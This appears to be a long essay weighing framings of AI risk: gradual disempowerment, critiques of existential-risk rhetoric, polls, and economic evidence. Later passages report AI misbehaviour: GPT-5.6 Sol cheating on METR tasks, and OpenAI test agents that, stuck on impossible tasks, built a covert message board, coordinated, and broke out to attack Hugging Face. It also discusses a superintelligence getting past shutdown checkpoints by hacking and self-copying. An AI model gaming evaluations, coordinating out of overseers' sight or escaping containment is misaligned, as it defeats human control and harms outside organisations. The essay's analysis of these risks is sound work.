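Kulveit and colleagues support taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, but they warn that using one institution to repair another in this way only moves the problem. Citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it, and they would have less to bargain with if the government ignored their interests.

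None of this requires an AI system to deceive anyone or seize power. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems would not be enough. Bostrom's 2002 paper already listed a slow "whimper" among the ways humanity might lose its future. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, put the probability of a gradual handover that ends in extinction at 50 percent, most of it between 2030 and 2040. That figure is a personal judgement, and others who accept the mechanism could reasonably choose a much lower one.

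### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual accounts treat society as too passive. In them, technology advances, each harm makes the next one worse, and nobody successfully fights back. Historically, people have organised against technologies, split into opposing camps and changed their minds. Jedlička expects major conflict over AI, and because people act on what they expect to happen, it may come before the most advanced systems exist.

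Jedlička is right that resistance mostly makes matters worse in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where objecting to surveillance leads to more of it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural opposition, but they regard limits on AI as stopgaps because any country that adopted them would fall behind those that did not. *Pacing the Frontier* gives some support to both sides. More than a thousand insiders organised in response to a danger they only expect, much as Jedlička would predict, but their letter also describes the competitive pressure that prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

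Norway is an exception to the comparison with oil states. It became rich from oil but remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. That is a reason to strengthen institutions now, but the example has limits because Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, and a fully automated economy would not.

People might also dispute whether relative disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, since humanity would survive and billions of people could live comfortably with little influence over their civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity would still have lost most of what it could have done with its resources. Someone who cares mainly about living standards could accept the forecast of disempowerment without considering it an existential catastrophe.

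Gradual disempowerment begins with an economic transformation, so the most serious doubt about it is whether that transformation will happen. If a few human tasks stay essential, as in the simulation by Aghion and his co-authors, workers keep most of the income. Governments would then still need them as workers, and companies would still need them as customers. Essential human work offers much less protection against the agents that Carlsmith describes, because a few very capable ones could seek power while most people still had jobs.

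## The case against speaking of existential risk

Some critics want people to stop describing AI as an existential risk, whatever the chance of a catastrophe. They think the description does harm because it draws attention away from problems that AI already causes, shifts blame from companies to machines, makes products look powerful, and presents one future as inevitable. Most of them don't claim that the danger is imaginary, so evidence that the risk is real would not refute their argument.

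### Attention to present harms

Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Mollick says people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but he has a thousand other worries about things already on their way. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. He thinks that if the panic is all about AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

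AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, has a more theoretical objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise longtermism, which they define as the idea that far-future effects should dominate present decisions. Multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by countless future generations gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive now, including violations of their rights. Loi and his co-authors think that people who calculate in this way cannot weigh present harms fairly. They also point to money and influence. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and its fellowship programme placed a fellow with a senator who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy.

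This is a fair objection to some longtermists, but worry about extinction doesn't depend on their calculations. A 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today already amounts to 80 million expected deaths. People who reject expected-value calculations can still think that killing everyone would violate everyone's rights. And a large sum for safety research doesn't show that work on present harms lost any money.

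Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from interviews and opinion pieces. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate the debate on policy and call for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
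- Politicians write laws for future AI systems instead of present ones.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and his co-authors doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. As for politicians, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Concern about one danger of AI can also lead people to look for others rather than distract from them. Swoboda and his co-authors accept that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to stop an AI system from seeking power.

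Their evidence is mostly a handful of examples from 2023 and 2024, and one author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. They also rely partly on signs that interest in present harms has held steady or grown, but it might have grown more without the talk of extinction. For example, a parliamentary committee might go from 10 hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, to 40, with 15 about present harms and 25 about extinction. Hearings on present harms would have grown by half, but if all 40 would otherwise have been about present harms, talk of extinction has displaced 25 of them.

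### What the experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

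The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the May study, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (*p* = 0.051). The larger June study did not reproduce the fall. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

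This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, but a finance ministry cannot spend the same money twice, and a legislature has limited time and few experts. Several years of warnings, backed by lobbying and grants, might also have effects that five headlines do not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

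Governments' record so far is mixed. *The Stories We Govern By* credits scholars of present harms with informing the European Union's AI Act, and describes Britain's AI Security Institute as working on both loss of control and present problems such as bias. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, but it also set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, which is a poor guide to whether a small hiring program discriminates. Governments can work on both existential risk and present harms, though nobody knows what they would have done about present harms if no one had mentioned extinction.

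### What the public worries about

Polls show whether fear of extinction has crowded out other worries among voters, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. In 2025, YouGov found that concern had risen since March of that year. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the question is ambiguous, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely but very bad could honestly choose either end of the scale.

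Polls give a different picture when they ask how likely extinction is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent called extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a mid-September Politico poll in which 63 percent of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Of all adults polled, 17 percent thought this almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Shortly before the poll, current and former Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone.

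Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said that AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55 percent thought slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. Support was lower when Politico asked about a pause, with 48 percent in favour and 31 percent against.

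These fears exist alongside more ordinary ones. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In Pew Research Center (2026), the share of respondents expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. If warnings of extinction were displacing worry about jobs, that share would probably have fallen, though polls cannot show what caused the rise.

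Campaigners have a different reason to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the existential framing is a weak campaign message, and it is also less likely to be monopolising public attention.

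### Who is responsible

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked during the July 2026 test. Some commentators marvelled at the models behind the attack, and others called for a ban on superintelligence. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, the law professor Klonick (2026) thinks both groups should have focused on OpenAI, which had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test and failed to contain them. Klonick objects that describing the machine as uncontrollable treats a company's failure as a property of its product.

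Klonick also argues that the story leads to the wrong laws. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Klonick would prefer independent audits of how companies contain their models, liability for harm to outsiders, security standards for internal tests and mandatory incident reporting. She says most existing and proposed rules do not cover models that companies use only internally.

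Klonick is right that "the model escaped" can hide the people who set up the test. But people can blame the company without thinking the machine is harmless. If a zoo leaves a cage open, the zoo is at fault, and more so if the animal inside is a tiger. Fear of rogue AI also led to the bill that Klonick criticises, which would hold companies accountable in at least one way. By her own account, it would make them report safety incidents, which is one of the measures she wants.

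A related argument puts human failings at the centre. In the reconstruction by Swoboda and his co-authors, it runs as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation.
2. If so, reducing the relevant failings would reduce the risk.
3. People have good reasons to reduce those failings anyway.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

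Swoboda and his co-authors find the step to the conclusion weakest, because people may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. For example, a company that had never considered whether a model might recognise a test would not know that trusting the test result was careless. They also question the first premise. If it covers every decision that contributes to a disaster, it is true of all technology and uninformative about AI. If it covers only obvious faults, it may be false, because researchers working separately and responsibly could produce results that are dangerous in combination. Swoboda and his co-authors add that people might not overcome their failings in time, and that with superintelligence they might get only one chance.

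### Whether warnings are advertising

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. A warning that a product could destroy the world is also a claim that the product is extremely powerful. Klonick, for example, reads OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in as both an apology and an advertisement. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Hugging Face also became an OpenAI customer when OpenAI gave it access to models for cyber defence. Klonick does not think OpenAI staged the incident.

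Loi and colleagues suggest why companies might find extinction a convenient subject. If AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter, whereas rules against discrimination or emotional manipulation cost money now. Some critics therefore suspect companies of using warnings about extinction to avoid regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), also accuses some company heads of self-interest, but he thinks they use warnings to get regulation that would protect them from start-ups and free software. Both suspicions could be right if companies want only rules that hurt their rivals, but getting only those rules would take a lot of influence over governments.

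Events in 2026 suggest that AI companies don't gain that much from calling their products dangerous. Klonick reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Officials may have been more worried about hacking than about extinction, but a company that calls its product dangerous cannot choose which danger officials act on. Such warnings also hurt companies' reputations. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and only 11 percent thought AI was having a positive effect on society. Swoboda and his co-authors point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of what they sold.

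These costs make it hard to believe that the warnings are only marketing, but they don't prove that the companies are sincere. A few weeks of lost sales could be worth it if seeming powerful helped a company raise billions from investors. The best evidence of sincerity comes from people who gave something up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise the industry freely, and an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in September 2026 because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity.

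### Whether the framing makes AI seem inevitable

Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society rely as much on beliefs about history as on knowledge of computers. They must assume that machines can be intelligent, that long-run patterns of change will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Such beliefs have a poor record. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating partly from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made similar mistakes. Theodore Modis, who thinks technologies level off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72 percent of people, but in the United States it is now about 92 percent.

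Persuading companies that a dangerous AI system is inevitable can also lead them to build it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two companies gains 10 if both hold back, nothing if it holds back while the other builds, and 6 if it builds, whatever the other does. If each sees a 30 percent chance that the other will build, it expects 7 from holding back, so both wait. If both are persuaded that the chance is 60 percent, each expects only 4 from holding back, so both build.

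This danger is real, but it comes from confident forecasts of powerful AI, whether hopeful or fearful. Fisher and Severini set aside whether the results would be good or bad, so their criticism applies equally to people who are certain of an economic transformation. They accept that a more modest, probabilistic version of the belief can be defended, and a warning about existential risk needs only that version. Carlsmith, for instance, gave his first premise a probability of 65 percent.

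*The Stories We Govern By* finds the same sense of a fixed future in all three manifestos it examines, including the one about present harms. Each presents its predicted future as certain unless people take the measures it recommends. But a doctor who says that an untreated infection will kill a patient isn't calling the death inevitable. People who want a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence must think governments can still stop it. The objection is much stronger against anyone who says dangerous AI will arrive regardless and that their own company should therefore build it first.

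The opposite mistake is to assume that people will have plenty of chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises simply not building a malevolent, all-powerful computer. Swoboda and his colleagues describe a longer version of this argument, in which a catastrophe would require people to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let the system reach weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. According to this argument, people can prevent the catastrophe if they can intervene at any of these five checkpoints.

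Swoboda and his co-authors think the last four checkpoints offer little protection, because a superintelligence could get past them by means that Carlsmith also lists, such as hacking and copying itself. Their reply depends heavily on defining superintelligence as something far better than people at almost everything, so it won't convince Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject that idea. They doubt the first checkpoint for more practical reasons. People would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, even though new abilities sometimes surprise developers, and competitors would have to stop together. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. By October 2026, leaders of such companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, the Los Angeles Times reported. Agreement now looks more likely than it did, though companies may still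 not join a slowdown that their leaders call for.

### Bad effects and false claims

Talk of existential risk might distract officials, help companies sell their products or start a race, whether or not the risk is real. When *Nature*'s editors called such talk unconstructive in 2023, they were mostly making a claim about its effects. To show that the risk is negligible, a critic has to find a false premise in the argument for it or show that the probabilities people attach to it are guesswork.

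Motives affect how strong a warning is as evidence. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and then hears a company warn of it. If the company would be twice as likely to give that warning when the risk was real, the estimate should rise to about 9.5 percent. If the company would give the warning either way, to impress investors, the estimate should stay at 5 percent and not fall, because an uninformative warning isn't evidence of safety.

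The bad effects matter more for deciding what to do, because any neglect of present harms counts against a public campaign about existential risk. If the campaign also persuaded companies or countries to race, it could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. People who think the risk is real therefore have the strongest reason to take these objections seriously. An official who shared their fear could follow Klonick's advice and press for audits and liability without mentioning extinction in public.

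## What AI has done to the economy so far

Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces this spread to three questions that data can begin to answer: which tasks AI can do, whether the economy can absorb what AI companies produce, and whether AI can automate invention. In May 2026, the essay said sceptics had been more accurate so far, but noted that people who expect explosive growth had not predicted it for 2026.

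### Which tasks AI can do

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. It hires specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The table gives some of the horizons METR (2026) published in January.

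| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |

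Some of these values changed after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. The trend is clearer than any single value. The longest horizon doubled about every 197 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. At those rates, it would multiply by about 3.6, 7 and 17, respectively, in a year.

Part of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Lengthening the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.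 Models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which may have made progress since 2024 look faster than it was.

Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for this and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, but this error would multiply every model's horizon by the same amount, leaving the doubling time unchanged. It would matter more if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

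METR cannot reliably measure the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its January task set. That set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just 5 of them.

Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. According to R&D World, Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. It was over 270 hours when METR counted cheating as success. When METR excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

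In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) announces the results and reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities still grew exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a model for a program that runs, but they may have to wait a year to learn whether the model chose a good research direction.

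This result fits Acemoglu's distinction between easy tasks and hard ones, such as teaching a class of teenagers, where success is difficult to measure. Korinek thinks difficulty is a continuous scale and that AI will keep progressing to harder tasks. METR's results support Acemoglu's view of today's models, but showing whether the gap is closing would take several rounds of the new tests.

Even a reliable horizon would be weak evidence about whole jobs. METR explains that its eight-hour tasks resemble what a new employee could do in a day without experienced colleagues' knowledge of the firm. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He finds that OpenAI's horizon for internal tasks at 80 percent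 reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind.

AI Frontiers expects the labour market to show which tasks AI can do. If copywriters' wages fall while nurses' and electricians' hold up, Acemoglu is right that AI struggles with hard tasks. If wage gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain, AI is spreading into harder work. In May those gaps were not shrinking. This test could mislead for some years, though, because wages in Korinek and Suh's scenarios rise at first and collapse only later.

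Evidence on employment is also hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reports that no study had yet found a significant effect of AI on the labour market as a whole, and that Yale's Budget Lab had found no AI-driven changes. Programmers are the most likely exception. Federal Reserve researchers found that growth in US programming jobs had nearly halved since ChatGPT appeared, and that there were about 500,000 fewer of these jobs after three years than they would have expected.

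They caution that this doesn't mean 500,000 people lost their jobs. The number of programmers could still be growing, and the size of the shortfall depends on how much growth one would have expected without AI. An earlier study by researchers at several US universities found that the slump for programmers and writers began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so something else must have started it, though AI could have prolonged it. National totals could also miss a fall in hiring that affected only people looking for their first job in an exposed occupation.

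### Whether the economy can absorb it

Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points to yearly productivity growth over a decade, while the OECD expects barely 0.5. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to how much each thinks institutions will slow adoption. Before a hospital can use AI to read its scans, for example, regulators have to approve the system as a medical device, insurers have to agree to pay for it, and somebody has to decide who is liable if it misses a tumour. Goldman Sachs expects the profit motive to overcome such obstacles, and AI might help by doing some of the paperwork.

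US Census Bureau data showed that fewer than 10 percent of firms in most sectors used AI, according to AI Frontiers. The Bureau originally asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so a shop that used a chatbot to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. It later asked about AI in any business function, which produces a higher figure, so part of the jump in adoption between the two series comes from the new wording. AI Frontiers focuses more on the direction of adoption than its level, especially in regulated industries that employ many people, such as health care.

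Adopting AI may also have little effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three. If productivity means output per worker, they also expected to employ about 0.6 percent fewer people. These changes are modest, but the expected productivity gain is about twice what Acemoglu expects for the whole economy over ten years.

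#### A company that doubled its output of code

AI has spread furthest in software, so gains should appear there first. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. He set the target in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

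Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month before the order to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of the increase came from AI, because other things changed at the company during those months. To separate the effects, He and colleagues compared each developer's work before and after adopting AI, then compared that change with what happened to coworkers in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the usual 5 percent level. Those methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice, as this one seemed to. Output rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use.

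The company had trouble checking so much code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People looked at 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. The share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, but that measure can miss faults that nobody has noticed yet.

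AI helped much more in newer projects than in older ones. Output rose 44 percent in projects the company had started since 2022. In older projects the estimated increase was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from no effect. Electric motors likewise helped most in factories designed for them. The company also paid for as much AI as its engineers wanted and encouraged them to experiment, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

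#### From code to finished products

A pull request has no value to a customer until it becomes part of a working product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows how much activity rose after developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

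| Stage of production | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

A seventeenfold increase in code led to 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to launch. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows at 0.25, compared with the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use for the whole economy. If the lower figure applied everywhere, making half of all tasks free could multiply output by at most 2.5, instead of 4. That figure may not hold outside software, the only field where Demirer and colleagues measured it, and it could rise as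 AI takes over reviewing.

The study also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the additional apps were poor or customers had not found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study omits software that companies write for their own use, where some of the gains may be. Even so, it is strong evidence that counts of code greatly overstate what AI has added to the economy.

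### Whether AI can automate invention

METR's study of Anthropic gives the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks to be close to twice the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration and attributed about 80 percent of it to AI, though it called that share very uncertain. If both estimates are right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

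The result surprised some specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the 1.9-fold estimate comes from the benchmark index that Anthropic itself uses, and METR warns that these benchmarks cover work that is easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR found no major bottleneck ahead in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

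#### How strong the feedback is

A faster pace does not show that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues work out what would make the acceleration self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue even if the company added no people or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

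The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast the effort going into them grows. The efficiency of algorithms and the research effort both seem to have roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. The last quantity is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms (halving the computing needed to train a model of given ability) adds about 4.5 points.

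The middle quantity is the least certain. The product exceeds 1 only if this quantity is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point of capability must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that each point has added around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6.

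With a product of 0.6, a doubling of efficiency gives researchers better AI, which eventually multiplies efficiency by another 1.5. The next gain is a factor of about 1.3, then 1.15, and the effect dies away. At 15 percent, each doubling would lead to another doubling.

This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but they cite one estimate that it improves tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. Using that figure and changing nothing else more than doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7, so the current 9 percent would already be enough. Other evidence suggests a lower return. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than Cunningham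 and colleagues assumed, each unit of it achieves less.

In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also think the 9 percent has been rising. The paper's result is better evidence that the feedback had not clearly taken off by September 2026 than that it won't take off later.

#### Research outside AI companies

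Self-sustaining progress in AI might still do little for the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. An AI system could become extremely good at making models cheaper to train without getting much better at running a hospital. In METR's November results, models improved fastest at work that a computer can check, which makes this a realistic possibility.

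AI Frontiers would therefore look for changes in science as a whole. If invention were being automated, research output would grow with spending on computing rather than with the number of researchers. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has cut the work on some problems from months to hours. But as of May, American researchers were not producing noticeably more patents each, and new drugs were not reaching approval any faster. Some delay is inevitable, since a drug that AI helped design in 2025 would still need years of trials.

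### Predictions and observations

The existential risk framing makes few predictions about the economy, because a dangerous AI system could exist before most firms had any use for it. The table compares all three framings with observations up to November 2026.

| Measure | General-purpose technology | Economic transformation | Existential risk | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | Capability may grow quickly | Growth continues and reaches hard-to-check work | Growth continues and reaches skills that bring power | Horizons doubled every 3 to 7 months; latest readings unreliable; judgement weak |
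| Use by firms | Spreads over decades | Spreads quickly once AI can replace workers | No clear prediction | Below 10 percent in most US sectors in May 2026; wording affects the figure |
| Finished software | Human steps limit the gains | AI takes over those steps too | No clear prediction | Commits up 180 percent, releases up 30 |
| Productivity | Little change for years | Large gains, with or without an initial delay | No clear prediction | Nine in ten executives saw no effect |
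| Jobs | People move between tasks and occupations | AI eventually replaces much human labour | No clear prediction | Slower growth in programming jobs; no clear effect overall |
| AI research | Faster, but human and physical limits remain | Feedback becomes strong enough to drive growth | Progress may outrun people's ability to control AI | About twice as fast at Anthropic; feedback probably not yet self-sustaining |

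Economists cannot yet use the figures for adoption, productivity and jobs to distinguish a long delay from a slow start to a transformation. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2023 and its contribution rose by another 0.1 every year, it would add 0.4 points in 2026 and 0.9 in 2031. If it instead added 0.05 points in 2023 and its contribution doubled every year, it would also add 0.4 points in 2026, but 12.8 in 2031. Economists would struggle to detect 0.4 points among the ordinary ups and downs of the economy, let alone tell which path it belonged to.

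Rising time horizons do not help decide between the framings either, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may advance rapidly. The software studies are more informative because they show human work limiting the gains in an industry that adopted AI early and faces little regulation. They are evidence against the expectation that better AI would raise output in proportion, but a transformation could still follow if AI learned to review and launch software as well. Repeating the measurements with newer tools would test this. If releases began to catch up with commits, that would suggest human work was limiting output less. If the gap stayed as wide while models kept improving, the case for a long delay before any transformation would be much stronger.

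## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about loss of control

The best evidence on whether people can keep AI systems under control comes from a series of incidents in 2026, in which AI agents went outside the tests that companies had set them and broke into other organisations' computers. Adoption and productivity figures are little help in judging this.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. To measure the most they could do, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and left out the filters it uses in its products (OpenAI, 2026). In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a particular weakness and must retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it has broken in. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

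Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and one of them set up an improvised message board on a service that they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed on the board.

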